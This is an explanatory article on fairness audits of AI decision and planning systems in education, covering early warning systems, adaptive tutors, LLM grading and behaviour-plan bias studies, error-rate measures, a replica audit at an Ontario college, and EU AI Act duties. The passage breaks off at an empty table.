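# Fairness audits of AI decision and planning systems in education

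## How AI systems make decisions about students, and what an audit measures

Schools, colleges and education authorities use AI systems to identify students who may fail, choose a student's next exercise, mark essays, and help decide who gets a place or extra support. A fairness audit is a documented examination of whether such a system treats groups of people differently in ways that matter, and why. Auditors usually compare protected groups, whose members share a trait protected on legal or ethical grounds, such as sex, race, age or disability. They sometimes add groups that matter locally, such as international students or students who are the first in their family to attend college.

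Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, sort the field into five groups of tasks, from estimating what a learner knows to helping teachers plan. They also point out that the effects of educational decisions accumulate, so an unfair one does more lasting harm than a bad film recommendation. For an auditor, it is more useful to divide systems into four kinds, based on what happens to the student after the system produces its output.

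### Four kinds of system

Early warning systems predict which students will fail or leave, so that staff can offer support. *DMP_AI* (Yang, 2024) cites a 2014 study that found such systems in about 90% of American four-year colleges, and a 2016 report that found them in slightly more than half of public high schools. For *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues worked with a public college in Ontario where risk scores shape the caseloads of student advisors. The college bought a platform that selects and trains the prediction model automatically. Its data staff could see little of that process and could not change the algorithm the platform chose. Because the researchers could not experiment on the live system, they built a copy of the same general type. They had 168,550 of the college's student records, trained the copy on half of them, used a quarter to adjust its probabilities,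 and tested it on the remaining 42,138. The copy makes its predictions at enrolment, from data such as high school grades, English scores, age, gender and part of the postal code. The researchers do not expect its exact error rates to hold for the live system.

Adaptive tutors choose a student's next task. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran one in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Every student had the same lectures and the same chatbot for help. The researchers randomly assigned each student to either a fixed series of problems, ordered from easy to hard, or problems that an algorithm picked one at a time.

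Other systems grade students or help decide whom to admit. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of eighth-grade writing and varied only the description of the student who had supposedly written them. The scores shifted with race, social class and type of school. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), four language models gave written feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. Students whom the prompt identified by race, language or disability often got more praise and less substantive criticism for the same text, a kind of unfairness that grades would not show. On admissions, *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) works through a hypothetical case in which a model learns from past students which application data are associated with college success. Admissions officers then either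 read its predictions alongside each application or read only the applications above a cut-off.

The newest group consists of tutors and planning tools that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. One example is Khanmigo, the tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy. According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), each Khanmigo feature combines a model with standing instructions, a filter on what students type, and extra steps such as a program that checks the student's mathematics. Khanmigo also has a tool for teachers that drafts individualized education programs. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) notes that these are legally binding documents for children in special education in the United States. Similar tools write behaviour plans. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating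 student behavior plans* (2025), the non-profit Common Sense Media gave tools from MagicSchool and Google the same description of a struggling, aggressive student, 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. The plans for the Black-coded names were more punitive. Few of these plans looked wrong on their own, and a teacher who asks for one plan has nothing to compare it with.

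### A prediction or a plan

An early warning system uses what a college knows about a student to produce a single predictive score, which a person may or may not act on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying the prediction, the decision and the outcome together, because an accurate score doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. In one of its two education cases, a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising protocol raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In the other, an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested weak effects or none. An audit of the scores can therefore establish which students were flagged, but not which of them benefited.

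A planning model chooses a sequence of actions for a student in order to reach a goal. The *state* is the information the model has at a given moment, such as its estimate of what the student knows. An *action* is something the model can do next. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state, often written as a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Designers express the goal as a numerical *reward*. In the tutor that *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes, the reward for each step is the student's immediate learning gain. The policy is designed to maximize the total reward over time, so it may choose a step with a small gain now if that leads to larger gains later.

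In the Taipei tutor, for example, the state has three components: how well the student performs at the start of a module, the best they could perform, and how fast they improve. The tutor cannot observe any of these, so it keeps many guesses and reweights them after each problem, based on signs such as how many serious attempts the student needed and how sensible their questions to the chatbot were. The action is to choose one of four difficulty levels for the next problem. The tutor samples many possible sequences of problems, simulates how the student would do on each, and takes the first step of the best one. It repeats this process after each problem.

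An auditor can eventually check a prediction about whether a student will finish, but the records don't show which exercise the student should have been given. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes the general difficulty, known as the credit-assignment problem, in which a result follows a long series of choices with no indication of which one produced it. An auditor faces much the same problem, and judging a whole learning path is even harder than judging one step.

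An auditor can compare how much each group gained. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 students and found that the adaptive sequence raised scores on a supervised written exam by 0.15 standard deviations over the fixed one. Beginners gained 0.215, while students with prior Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008). Students at less selective schools gained 0.173, while those at more selective schools gained a statistically insignificant 0.039. These results are encouraging, but neither prior skill nor school tier defines a protected group, and an average exam score doesn't show whether the policy kept some students on easier problems than they could have managed.

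### Error rates in a group of 1,000 students

Nearly every dispute about fairness audits relies on the simple arithmetic of predictors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 700 will finish their programme and 300 will not. The base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome, so the base rate for finishing is 70%. An early warning system flags 70 of the finishers (10%) and 210 of the others (70%).

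| | Predicted to succeed | Flagged as at risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Do not finish | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is 280 out of 1,000, or 28%. This is probably slightly more than advisors could handle, because McConvey and colleagues treat flag rates of roughly 8 to 25% as realistic for their college. The true positive rate is the share of successful students whom the system predicted would succeed, here 630 out of 700, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful students whom the system predicted would succeed, here 90 out of 300, or 30%.

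"Positive" in these definitions means "predicted to succeed", so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system expects to do fine and whom nobody contacts. Many papers on dropout instead use the medical convention, in which a positive test indicates a problem. For Kizilcec and Lee, for instance, a positive is a student whom the system expects to drop out. Under their convention, the same predictions in the table above give a true positive rate of 70% (210 of 300) and a false positive rate of 10% (70 of 700).

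Figures from studies that use the other convention must be converted before they can be compared with the ones here. The true positive rate here is 100% minus the other convention's false positive rate, and the false positive rate here is 100% minus the other convention's true positive rate. For example, one of Kizilcec and Lee's examples has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, which convert to a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 80%.

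Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The system in the table classifies 840 of 1,000 students correctly. A system that flagged nobody would still classify 700 correctly and have a perfect true positive rate, but it would miss all 300 students who needed attention.

The harm from an error depends on how the institution uses the prediction. When an early warning system flags a student who goes on to finish, that student takes up an advising slot and may feel singled out. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) point out in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that the same error in admissions could lead to the student being rejected. If a system wrongly predicts success, an applicant gets admitted, but an enrolled student goes without help.

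### Measures of fairness

An auditor calculates these rates for each group and compares them. Statistical parity holds when each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate. Equalized odds holds when each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only the same true positive rate. Calibration holds when the system's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, about 70% of the students given a 70% chance of finishing should finish, and an auditor checks this within each group.

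The Ontario copy, after the researchers had calibrated it, gave these results for domestic and international students:

| | Domestic | International |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to succeed | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| True positive rate | 92.1% | 98.1% |
| False positive rate | 43.8% | 56.3% |

The system fails statistical parity by 16 percentage points and equalized odds on both rates. It is less clear which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues treat international students as the advantaged group because the system predicts success for them more often. But that prediction is favourable only to students who do not need help, and more than half of the international students who went on to fail, withdraw or transfer would not have appeared on any advisor's list.

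Gándara and Anahideh trained models on a large national survey of American students to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. Among students who did earn one, the models had wrongly predicted failure for 20% of Black, 21% of Hispanic, 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. The true positive rates were therefore 80%, 79%, 88% and 94%. Among students who did not earn a degree, the average predicted probability of success was 68% for Asian, 61% for white, 39% for Black and 32% for Hispanic students. These averages suggest that the models more often fail to identify struggling white and Asian students, although they are not false positive rates.

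Kizilcec and Lee use the general names found in much of the technical literature. Their "independence" is statistical parity and their "separation" is equalized odds. "Sufficiency" is close to calibration, but it applies to the yes-or-no prediction. Of the students whom the system expects to drop out, the same share in each group should actually do so. They also show that sufficiency can guarantee little. Suppose 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A system flags every man, so a quarter of the men it flags drop out. It flags only a few women, chosen so badly that only a quarter of them drop out too. The system satisfies sufficiency, but every man gets support and almost all the women who need it get none.

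When base rates differ between groups, no system can satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration together, so someone has to choose among them. All the measures also depend on what the institution counts as success. The Ontario college records students as unsuccessful whether they fail, run out of money or transfer elsewhere. Equal error rates cannot establish that such a label has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people care about, in this case whether a student needs help.

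### Auditing systems whose output has no right answer

No later event proves a behaviour plan or a tutor's hint right or wrong, so nobody can fill in the table of 1,000 students for them. Auditors of language-model tools instead change only the student's apparent group and look for differences in the output. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), six models played a school counsellor and chose one of four answers about each of 900 described students. The researchers ran each description with 14 demographic labels and once with just "a student".

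When the model had little information beyond a student's label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on a four-point scale for graduation planning, and affluent students scored 0.39 points above. The average gap across groups was 0.19 with vague descriptions and fell to 0.07 with concrete grades and attendance figures. An audit that uses bare descriptions will therefore overstate the gaps at a school that supplies full records, while an audit that uses full records will miss how the model treats a new student who has no file.

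An audit's result also depends on how the auditor signals the student's group. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five language-model tutors teach the same simulated student mathematics, physics and chemistry. They compared, for example, whether the tutors spotted mistakes, broke problems into steps and corrected the student in a suitable tone. They measured each gap on a scale from −1 to 1 and treated anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as practically meaningful. One small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, looked the most even-handed when the student's background was stated outright, passing 0.10 in one of twelve combinations of subject and trait. When the only cue was a name, its gap reached 0.205. An auditor who ran only the explicit test would have missed this gap and recommended the model. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neither labels nor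 names, and tests whether writing style alone can change a grade.

Zhao and colleagues warn that passing their benchmark does not certify that a tutor is fair, partly because simulated students make different mistakes from real ones and ask for help differently. Using simulated students isolates the tutor's behaviour and avoids deliberately exposing real children to unequal treatment, but it cannot measure whether anyone learned less.

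### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, the provider (the organisation that builds or sells the system) or the deployer (the school, college or authority that uses it) tests its own system. A provider's staff can see everything, but they work for the company with the most to lose from a bad result. In a third-party audit, the provider or deployer commissions an outside body under a contract that sets what the auditor may examine and publish. An outside body can also audit a system without the consent of the provider or deployer. This requires no contract, but the auditor has only the access that any user could get.

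Common Sense Media tested the behaviour-plan tools by typing prompts into them as a teacher would. Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result. Outsiders cannot determine who was right, because the companies may have tested a different version or used different prompts. Google still switched off the shortcut in Google Classroom that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies, pending more tests, and MagicSchool said it was working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use such tools at all to generate behaviour plans or individualized education programs.

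The Ontario study comes close to a replica audit, though it doesn't fit any of these types exactly. In a replica audit, the auditor rebuilds a system from the same data and specification, then examines the copy. The college cooperated and supplied its records, but the researchers had no access to the vendor's model. They knew only the general type of model the platform used, so their copy was less exact than a replica audit requires.

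People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it. Some want institutions to run statistical tests by group on a regular schedule and act on the gaps. Others put disclosure first, with a named person or body responsible for each decision, because they think a rate changes little unless someone has to answer for it. Comparing groups also draws two objections. One is that equal rates can leave an unjust arrangement unchanged, and the other is that fairness is owed to each student individually, regardless of group totals.

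## The case for regular statistical audits

An advisor who works through a list of flagged students cannot tell who is missing from it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues illustrate this with a composite case based on fieldwork at their Ontario college. The early warning system gives an advisor forty names at the start of the autumn term. One of these students is coping well and does not need the appointment. An international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language is not on the list, because past international students usually finished and the system predicts that he will too. The advisor first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. Even then, she cannot tell from one case whether the system misses students like him more often than others.

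Some unfair algorithms get noticed without an audit because students can see the results. *Algorithmic Bias in Education and Steps Towards Fairness* (Baker, 2021) describes one that a British regulator used in 2020 in place of national exams. It lowered grades at poorer state schools relative to independent schools, and the authorities dropped it after an outcry. By contrast, a student whom an early warning system misses receives nothing that could prompt a protest.

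Baker works in learning analytics, the study of the data that students generate as they learn. He wants the field to review its algorithms more regularly, much as regulators review new medicines. He describes a path from unknown bias to known bias, and then to fairness and equity, and thinks education is mostly still at the start. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee call the problem "still mostly hidden" but say that bias is fairly simple to find once an auditor knows which groups the students belong to.

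Colleges can run statistical audits on inexpensive hardware. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained and audited dozens of models on a single consumer graphics card. A college that already holds the records has little excuse for not running an audit. Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, calls on colleges to monitor their models continuously, because a single audit at launch soon goes out of date.

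### The first audits of graduation predictions

The practice took hold in education around 2019. In *Evaluating fairness and generalizability in models predicting on-time graduation from college applications*, Hutt, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used 41,359 American college applications to predict who would graduate within four years. They used a statistical method to sort the applicants into five groups, each with similar social backgrounds, and compared those groups rather than one trait at a time.

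Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Models trained on only one group scored between 0.629 and 0.694. A single model trained on every group did 6 to 10% better.

To compare the groups they used a measure called ABROCA, which Gardner, Brooks and Baker had introduced the same year. A model gives each student a probability, and the college chooses a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other at every cut-off gives a curve known as the ROC curve. ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups, $a$ and $b$:

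$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \text{ROC}_a(t) - \text{ROC}_b(t) \right| \, dt$$

Here $t$ is the false positive rate and $\text{ROC}_a(t)$ is group $a$'s true positive rate at $t$. The formula takes the absolute difference between the curves because they can cross, and a plain difference in AUC would let an advantage at one cut-off cancel a disadvantage at another. Hutt and colleagues found similar values for all five groups.

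That result is weaker than it sounds because ABROCA measures only how well a model ranks students within each group. Two groups can have identical curves and still get very different error rates, because a shared cut-off can fall at different points on the two curves. An auditor therefore also needs the error rates at the cut-off the college actually uses.

In *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker chose their fairness measures based on how the predictions would be used. They had data on 14,706 students at a public research university in the southern United States, and advisors were going to use the models to offer support. They worried more about the false positive rate because a student wrongly predicted to graduate might get no help. All five models made this error more often for white students than for others, by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points,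 the same direction as in the national data of Gándara and Anahideh. Most other differences were not statistically significant. They also acknowledged that nobody had established how large a gap is acceptable.

### Setting up an audit

An audit begins with the decision the system informs, because that decision determines which kind of error does more harm. The auditor should write down which kind that is before seeing any results.

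The same goes for the definition of success. Dang and colleagues studied knowledge tracing models, which estimate from a student's past answers whether the next answer will be right, and which adaptive tutors use to decide what a student practises. One of their datasets came from the Open University in Britain, where they counted a score of 70 or more as correct. They then repeated the audit at 60 and at the official pass mark of 40. The gap between men and women was significant at 40, disappeared at 60 and came back at 70. A gap between students from poorer and better-off areas appeared only at 40. An auditor who picked the threshold afterwards could have reported whichever result was most convenient. (Whether the outcome label stands for a need for help at all is a separate doubt.)

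The next step is to list the groups to compare. Most come from law, but Baker and colleagues point to others that algorithms may treat differently, such as rural students, children of military families and slow learners. Some groups will be too small to audit. Anderson and colleagues had only 44 American Indian students and 22 Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students in their dataset, and they warned readers not to draw conclusions about them. The audit report should list such groups as unexamined, because readers may otherwise assume that the system treats them fairly.

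The auditor then needs each student's prediction, outcome and group, and the group is often the hardest to get. Dang and colleagues' other dataset had 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a mathematics platform, but 71% of the students had no label for family poverty. Baker blames privacy rules and ethics boards for some of these gaps, because researchers get approval more easily if they throw demographic data away. He suggests merging rare categories, or letting researchers run analyses on records they cannot see.

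McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this procedure at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, and reported it in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*. Their replica audit used the college's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, 61,375 for domestic students and 40,978 for international students.

The college uses separate models for the two populations because at admission it collects high school grades for domestic students and English test scores for international ones. The replica also uses separate models, with 45 pieces of information in all, including age, gender and whether a student is the first in the family to attend college. A student counts as successful only if they complete the programme within the allowed time. The researchers trained the models on earlier students and tested them on later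 ones, which is how a college would use them. The test covered 15,461 students, 9,209 domestic and 6,252 international.

The system's final step sorts students into three tiers of fixed size by their predicted chance of success. The lowest 23% go into the high-risk tier, the next 27% into the medium-risk tier, and the top half into the low-risk tier. The tier affects how much support a student is offered, so the stakes resemble those in Anderson and colleagues' case.

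### Counting errors at each stage

A gap between groups can enter through the records, the model or the rule that converts a score into a decision, so the auditor measures all three. In Centennial's records, for example, 85% of international students and 67% of domestic students succeeded. Among domestic students, 73% of women and 59% of men succeeded, and among international students, 89% of women and 82% of men did. Students aged 26 and over did better than those aged 20 and under.

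The models learned these patterns. In the table below, "missed" is the share of unsuccessful students whom the model predicted would succeed (the false positive rate), and "false alarm" is the share of successful students whom it predicted would fail (100% minus the true positive rate).

| | Domestic: missed | Domestic: false alarm | International: missed | International: false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
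| Women | 32% | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| Men | 23% | 17% | 18% | 8% |
| Aged 18 or under | 21% | 18% | 19% | 9% |
| 19–20 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| 21–25 | 29% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 26–30 | 33% | 9% | 25% | 3% |
| 31–35 | 41% | 7% | 29% | 5% |
| 36–40 | 61% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| 41–50 | 53% | 5% | 69% | 2% |

Error rates differ most by age. The domestic model missed 61% of the unsuccessful students aged 36 to 40 but only 20% of those aged 19 to 20. Older students usually finish, so the model often predicts success even for those who are about to drop out. It makes the opposite error with young students, wrongly predicting failure for 21% of the domestic students aged 19 to 20 who succeeded.

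The last step sorts students into risk tiers. Among students who did not succeed, 74% of men and 63% of women were placed in the high-risk tier. The researchers estimate that this gives intensive support to about 300 more men each year. They argue that the tiers amplify the models' disparities, and they present this as their main finding.

The numbers support a milder version of that claim. The tiers widened the gap between men and women somewhat, but most of it was already in the predictions. Before the tiers, the domestic model correctly predicted failure for 77% of unsuccessful men and 68% of unsuccessful women, a gap of 9 points. In the international model, the gap was 8 points before the tiers and 11 after. By the researchers' summary measure, the gap rose only from 36% to 40%. A college that fixed only the tiers would therefore still miss a larger share of unsuccessful women than of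 unsuccessful men.

Fixing the share of students in a tier causes a different problem. The high-risk tier contains 23% of students every year, however many need help. About 21% of the students in it went on to succeed. The medium tier includes everyone with a predicted chance of success between about 40% and 80%. McConvey and colleagues say that staff treat it as a sign of moderate need, when it partly reflects the model's uncertainty.

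That seems right, although their Brier scores do not support their claim that the medium tier is poorly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and it was 0.18 in the medium tier against 0.04 in the low tier. But middling probabilities produce high Brier scores even when they are correct. If students are each given a 60% chance of success and 60% of them succeed, the score is 0.24. To test calibration, an auditor has to compare predicted and actual success rates directly.

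### What "over-flagged" means for international students

McConvey and colleagues also conclude that the system disproportionately flags international students. This is puzzling at first, because international students succeed more often, and the table shows that successful international students were less likely to be wrongly flagged than successful domestic students.

The main figure behind the claim is that, among students who did not succeed, international students were 1.12 times as likely as domestic students to be in the high-risk tier. Taken alone, this means the system identified unsuccessful international students more reliably, which is an advantage if the tier brings useful help.

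"Over-flagged" makes more sense as a statement about the students who receive a flag. When few members of a group fail, false alarms can make up a larger share of its flags even though the model makes fewer of them. Applying the models' error rates for men to the success rates in the college's records gives these rough figures:

| Out of 100 men | Domestic | International |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeed | 59 | 82 |
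| Succeed, but predicted to fail | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Do not succeed, and predicted to fail | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| Share of failure predictions that are wrong | 24% | 31% |

The model predicts failure for about half as many international men, but those predictions are wrong more often. A high-risk label was also less accurate for international students than for domestic students in every age band the researchers report. At ages 21 to 25, for example, it was right 72% of the time for international students and 84% for domestic students.

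So international students who will fail are more likely to get attention, and successful ones are less likely to get an unnecessary flag, but a flag on an international student is still more likely to be a mistake. An audit report that says only that a group is "over-flagged" is unclear about which of these comparisons it is based on. The easiest remedy is to state which students each percentage is a percentage of.

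### Testing whether a gap is real

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same error rate, even if the system treats them identically. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups and repeatedly measured the gap between them using ABROCA. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test, 0.04 with 500, and 0.03 with 1,000, although the true value was always zero. Because ABROCA cannot be negative, random variation raises it, and an auditor with a small sample will tend to find bias whether or not there is any.

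Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, recommends a randomization test. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the students, recalculates the gap between groups, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled labels rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

It is just as easy to miss a gap that exists. Borchers calculated how often such a test would detect one. With 1,000 students, split evenly between the groups and between the outcomes, the test had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. A difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 students. If one group made up only 10% of the sample, even 2,000 students were too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Many colleges have fewer students than that, so when one reports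 no significant gap, it may only have had too few students to find one. Borchers suggests pooling data across institutions. A college could also pool several years of its own intakes, but it would then notice new problems later.

Regular audits also involve many tests, and some will look significant by chance. Dang and colleagues ran 44 in their main audit. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if there were no gaps, so they applied a standard correction for multiple tests. In the Open University data, age gaps had looked significant for all four of their models, but none remained significant after the correction.

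At Centennial, the difference between men and women in the high-risk tier is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for older international students are less certain. McConvey and colleagues don't publish the size of each age band or a margin of error for its rates. If the test group failed at the overall rate, it contained only about 940 unsuccessful international students, and probably few of them were in their late thirties. The 70% miss rate for that band could therefore be far from the true rate, though the steady rise with age among domestic students makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is due to chance.

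### Finding causes and writing the report

Once a gap appears real, the auditor looks for its cause. Baker and colleagues list several possibilities. The training data may contain too few students from a group. The labels may reflect prejudice, as when staff record violent behaviour by students of one race and overlook the same behaviour by others. A single model may also cover populations that should be modelled separately. Detectors of students' emotions worked worse for urban, rural and suburban students when trained on all three groups together. But Hutt and colleagues found that a combined model was better at predicting graduation, and Anderson and colleagues found almost no difference. There is no general rule, so an auditor has to test both combined and separate models.

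The most convincing way to identify the cause of a gap is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the gap goes away. Of the four knowledge tracing models that Dang and colleagues tested on Eedi, the most accurate also had the largest gap between poorer students and the rest, with an ABROCA of 0.023 against 0.018 for the others. It was the only one that estimated the difficulty of each question. When the researchers removed that component, the extra accuracy and the extra gap both disappeared. They also found that an average can hide the worst cases. In one mathematical skill the gap reached 0.122, about five times the overall figure, although gaps in single skills are noisy.

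McConvey and colleagues identified the stages at which the gaps appeared and observed that both models relied heavily on facts about the programme, such as its length and credential type. They did not retrain the models without age, which would have been the obvious way to find out how much of the age gap came from using age directly.

McConvey and colleagues draw on Simbeck, who proposes auditing learning analytics systems for fairness, transparency and robustness. Fairness covers the comparisons above. A system is transparent if staff and students can find out what information it uses, how it reaches a result and what the result means. Centennial's advisors receive a classification without the reasoning behind it and cannot contest it, so the system does poorly on transparency whatever its error rates. A system is robust if small errors or gaps in its input do not change its output much.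 An auditor could test this by altering a few grades slightly and counting how many students move to another tier. Students near a cut-off are the most likely to move, since a predicted chance of 79% puts someone in the medium tier and 81% in the low one. The Centennial audit measures fairness in detail but does not test robustness.

McConvey and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their audit. They audited a replica, which may differ from the live system in ways they could not check. The college had no data on race or disability, so they could not make two of the most important comparisons. They also had no record of who received help or how students responded. The audit can therefore show that the system would miss older students, but an experienced advisor may have found some of them anyway.

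A useful report presents these limits as prominently as the results. It should also state the system's version, the definition of success, the cut-offs, and the number of students in each group and with no group label, and include the tests that found nothing. Someone then has to act on the report. Dutta would make a college's institutional research and data governance offices responsible for audits. When an audit fails, Dang and colleagues suggest going back to the previous model or having a person review decisions for the affected students and topics. Correcting the scores afterwards is harder than it looks, and the interventions tested in *Fairness Theatre* often moved errors from one group to another.

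### When to audit again

The report should set the date of the next audit. Baker asks for regular reviews without naming an interval. A yearly audit suits most early warning systems because colleges admit most of their students on a yearly cycle. However, a college can't tell whether this year's entrants complete their programmes until they have had time to do so, so an annual count of errors covers students who enrolled some years ago. In the meantime, the college can compare flag rates by group as soon as each intake arrives, and check the flags against early signs such as who registers for the second term.

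Some events should prompt an early audit, most clearly a switch to a new type of model. Dang and colleagues advise a new audit after every such upgrade, because their most accurate model had the largest gap. The need is less clear after retraining. When they retrained two of their models on the same Eedi data from different random starting points, ABROCA changed by at most 0.0006. On the much smaller Open University dataset, the gap between men and women changed by up to 0.0034, which is a lot when the gap is under 0.02. Retraining on new records could change the gap more, because the patterns in the data may have changed too. A college with relatively few students should probably audit after every retraining.

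A new threshold needs an audit even if the model hasn't changed. If Centennial lost advisors and cut its high-risk tier from 23% of students to 15%, the predictions would stay the same, but more students who needed help would fall outside the tier, and they might not be spread evenly across groups.

The last trigger for a new audit is a change in who enrols. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew six-fold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 the federal government capped student visas. A model trained on the Centennial records, which stop in 2019, may be wrong about students who arrived after the cap, and the college would need a new audit to find out.

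## The case for disclosure and assigned responsibility

A college can run a careful audit and then leave the report unread. Suppose Centennial's analysts had found in a yearly review how many struggling older students the system missed. They would not have had to show the figure to anyone outside their office, and no manager would have had to explain it. A 38-year-old student in the low-risk tier would not have known that the tiers existed.

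People who put disclosure first think this is the main problem, and that better statistics won't fix it. They argue that nobody has to act on an error rate unless someone has to publish it, someone has to answer for it, and students can contest the decisions behind it. The British exam grades of 2020 support this view, because students knew an algorithm had helped set their grades, and the authorities gave way within days.

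Early warning systems are a harder case because the students they miss have no decision to appeal, so individual complaints will reveal false alarms far more often than misses. Someone has to publish the error rates for each group to expose the misses.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to turn this view into legal duties. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and for education they start on 2 December 2027.

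| Duty | Who must do what | Who can read the result | What follows from a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | The provider describes the design, data and tests, and keeps the file for ten years | National authorities, on request | An order to correct or withdraw the system; a fine |
| Instructions for use | The provider explains the system's purpose, accuracy and limits to the deployer | The deployer, and the public through the EU register | The same |
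| Logs | The system records its own operation; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Provider, deployer and national authorities | A fine |
| Public register | The provider registers the system; a public authority registers its use of it | Anyone | A fine; a public authority may not use an unregistered system |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, assess the risks to people's rights before first use | The national authority; a summary from public authorities goes in the register | Penalties under national law |
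| Notice | The deployer tells students that it uses the system in decisions about them | The student | A fine |
| Explanation | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The student who asks | A complaint to the national authority |
| Human oversight | The provider makes it possible to override the system; the deployer assigns trained staff with the authority to do so | Nobody outside, as a rule | A fine |

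The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state school could be fined for something in one country but not in another.

The technical documentation comes closest to a fairness audit. It must cover the system's accuracy for particular groups of people and the provider's tests for discriminatory effects. But the school that buys the system has no right to see it. The school gets the instructions for use, which must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the provider initially decides when that is.

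The logging duty fits education badly. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A college that deleted its logs after six months would lose its record of the system's predictions before anyone knew whether they were right.

The Act assigns responsibility for human oversight to particular people, who need the competence, training and authority to overrule the system. Centennial's arrangement, in which advisors cannot contest the system's labels, would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

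The Act lets a student demand an explanation but not a new decision. To seek a new decision, students in the EU have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation. It generally entitles people to human review of fully automated decisions that have serious effects, and to contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. A university that rejected applicants largely on a vendor's score might therefore owe them a review, even if an admissions officer signed the letters.

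No outsider has to check most of this before a sale. For the education uses on the Act's list, the provider certifies its own compliance. It is presumed to comply if it follows the EU's harmonised standards, technical specifications that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they had published one standard by then, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The process is also rather closed, even though the standards will determine much of what compliance means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a late-November request for more openness about how these bodies work.

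### Which school systems count as high-risk

The Act has a list of high-risk uses in its Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in 2026, and four of the uses concern education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
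- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of systems that fall outside the high-risk list and of systems that fall within it but qualify for an exemption for minor tasks.

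| Use | High-risk | Not on the list | On the list but exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
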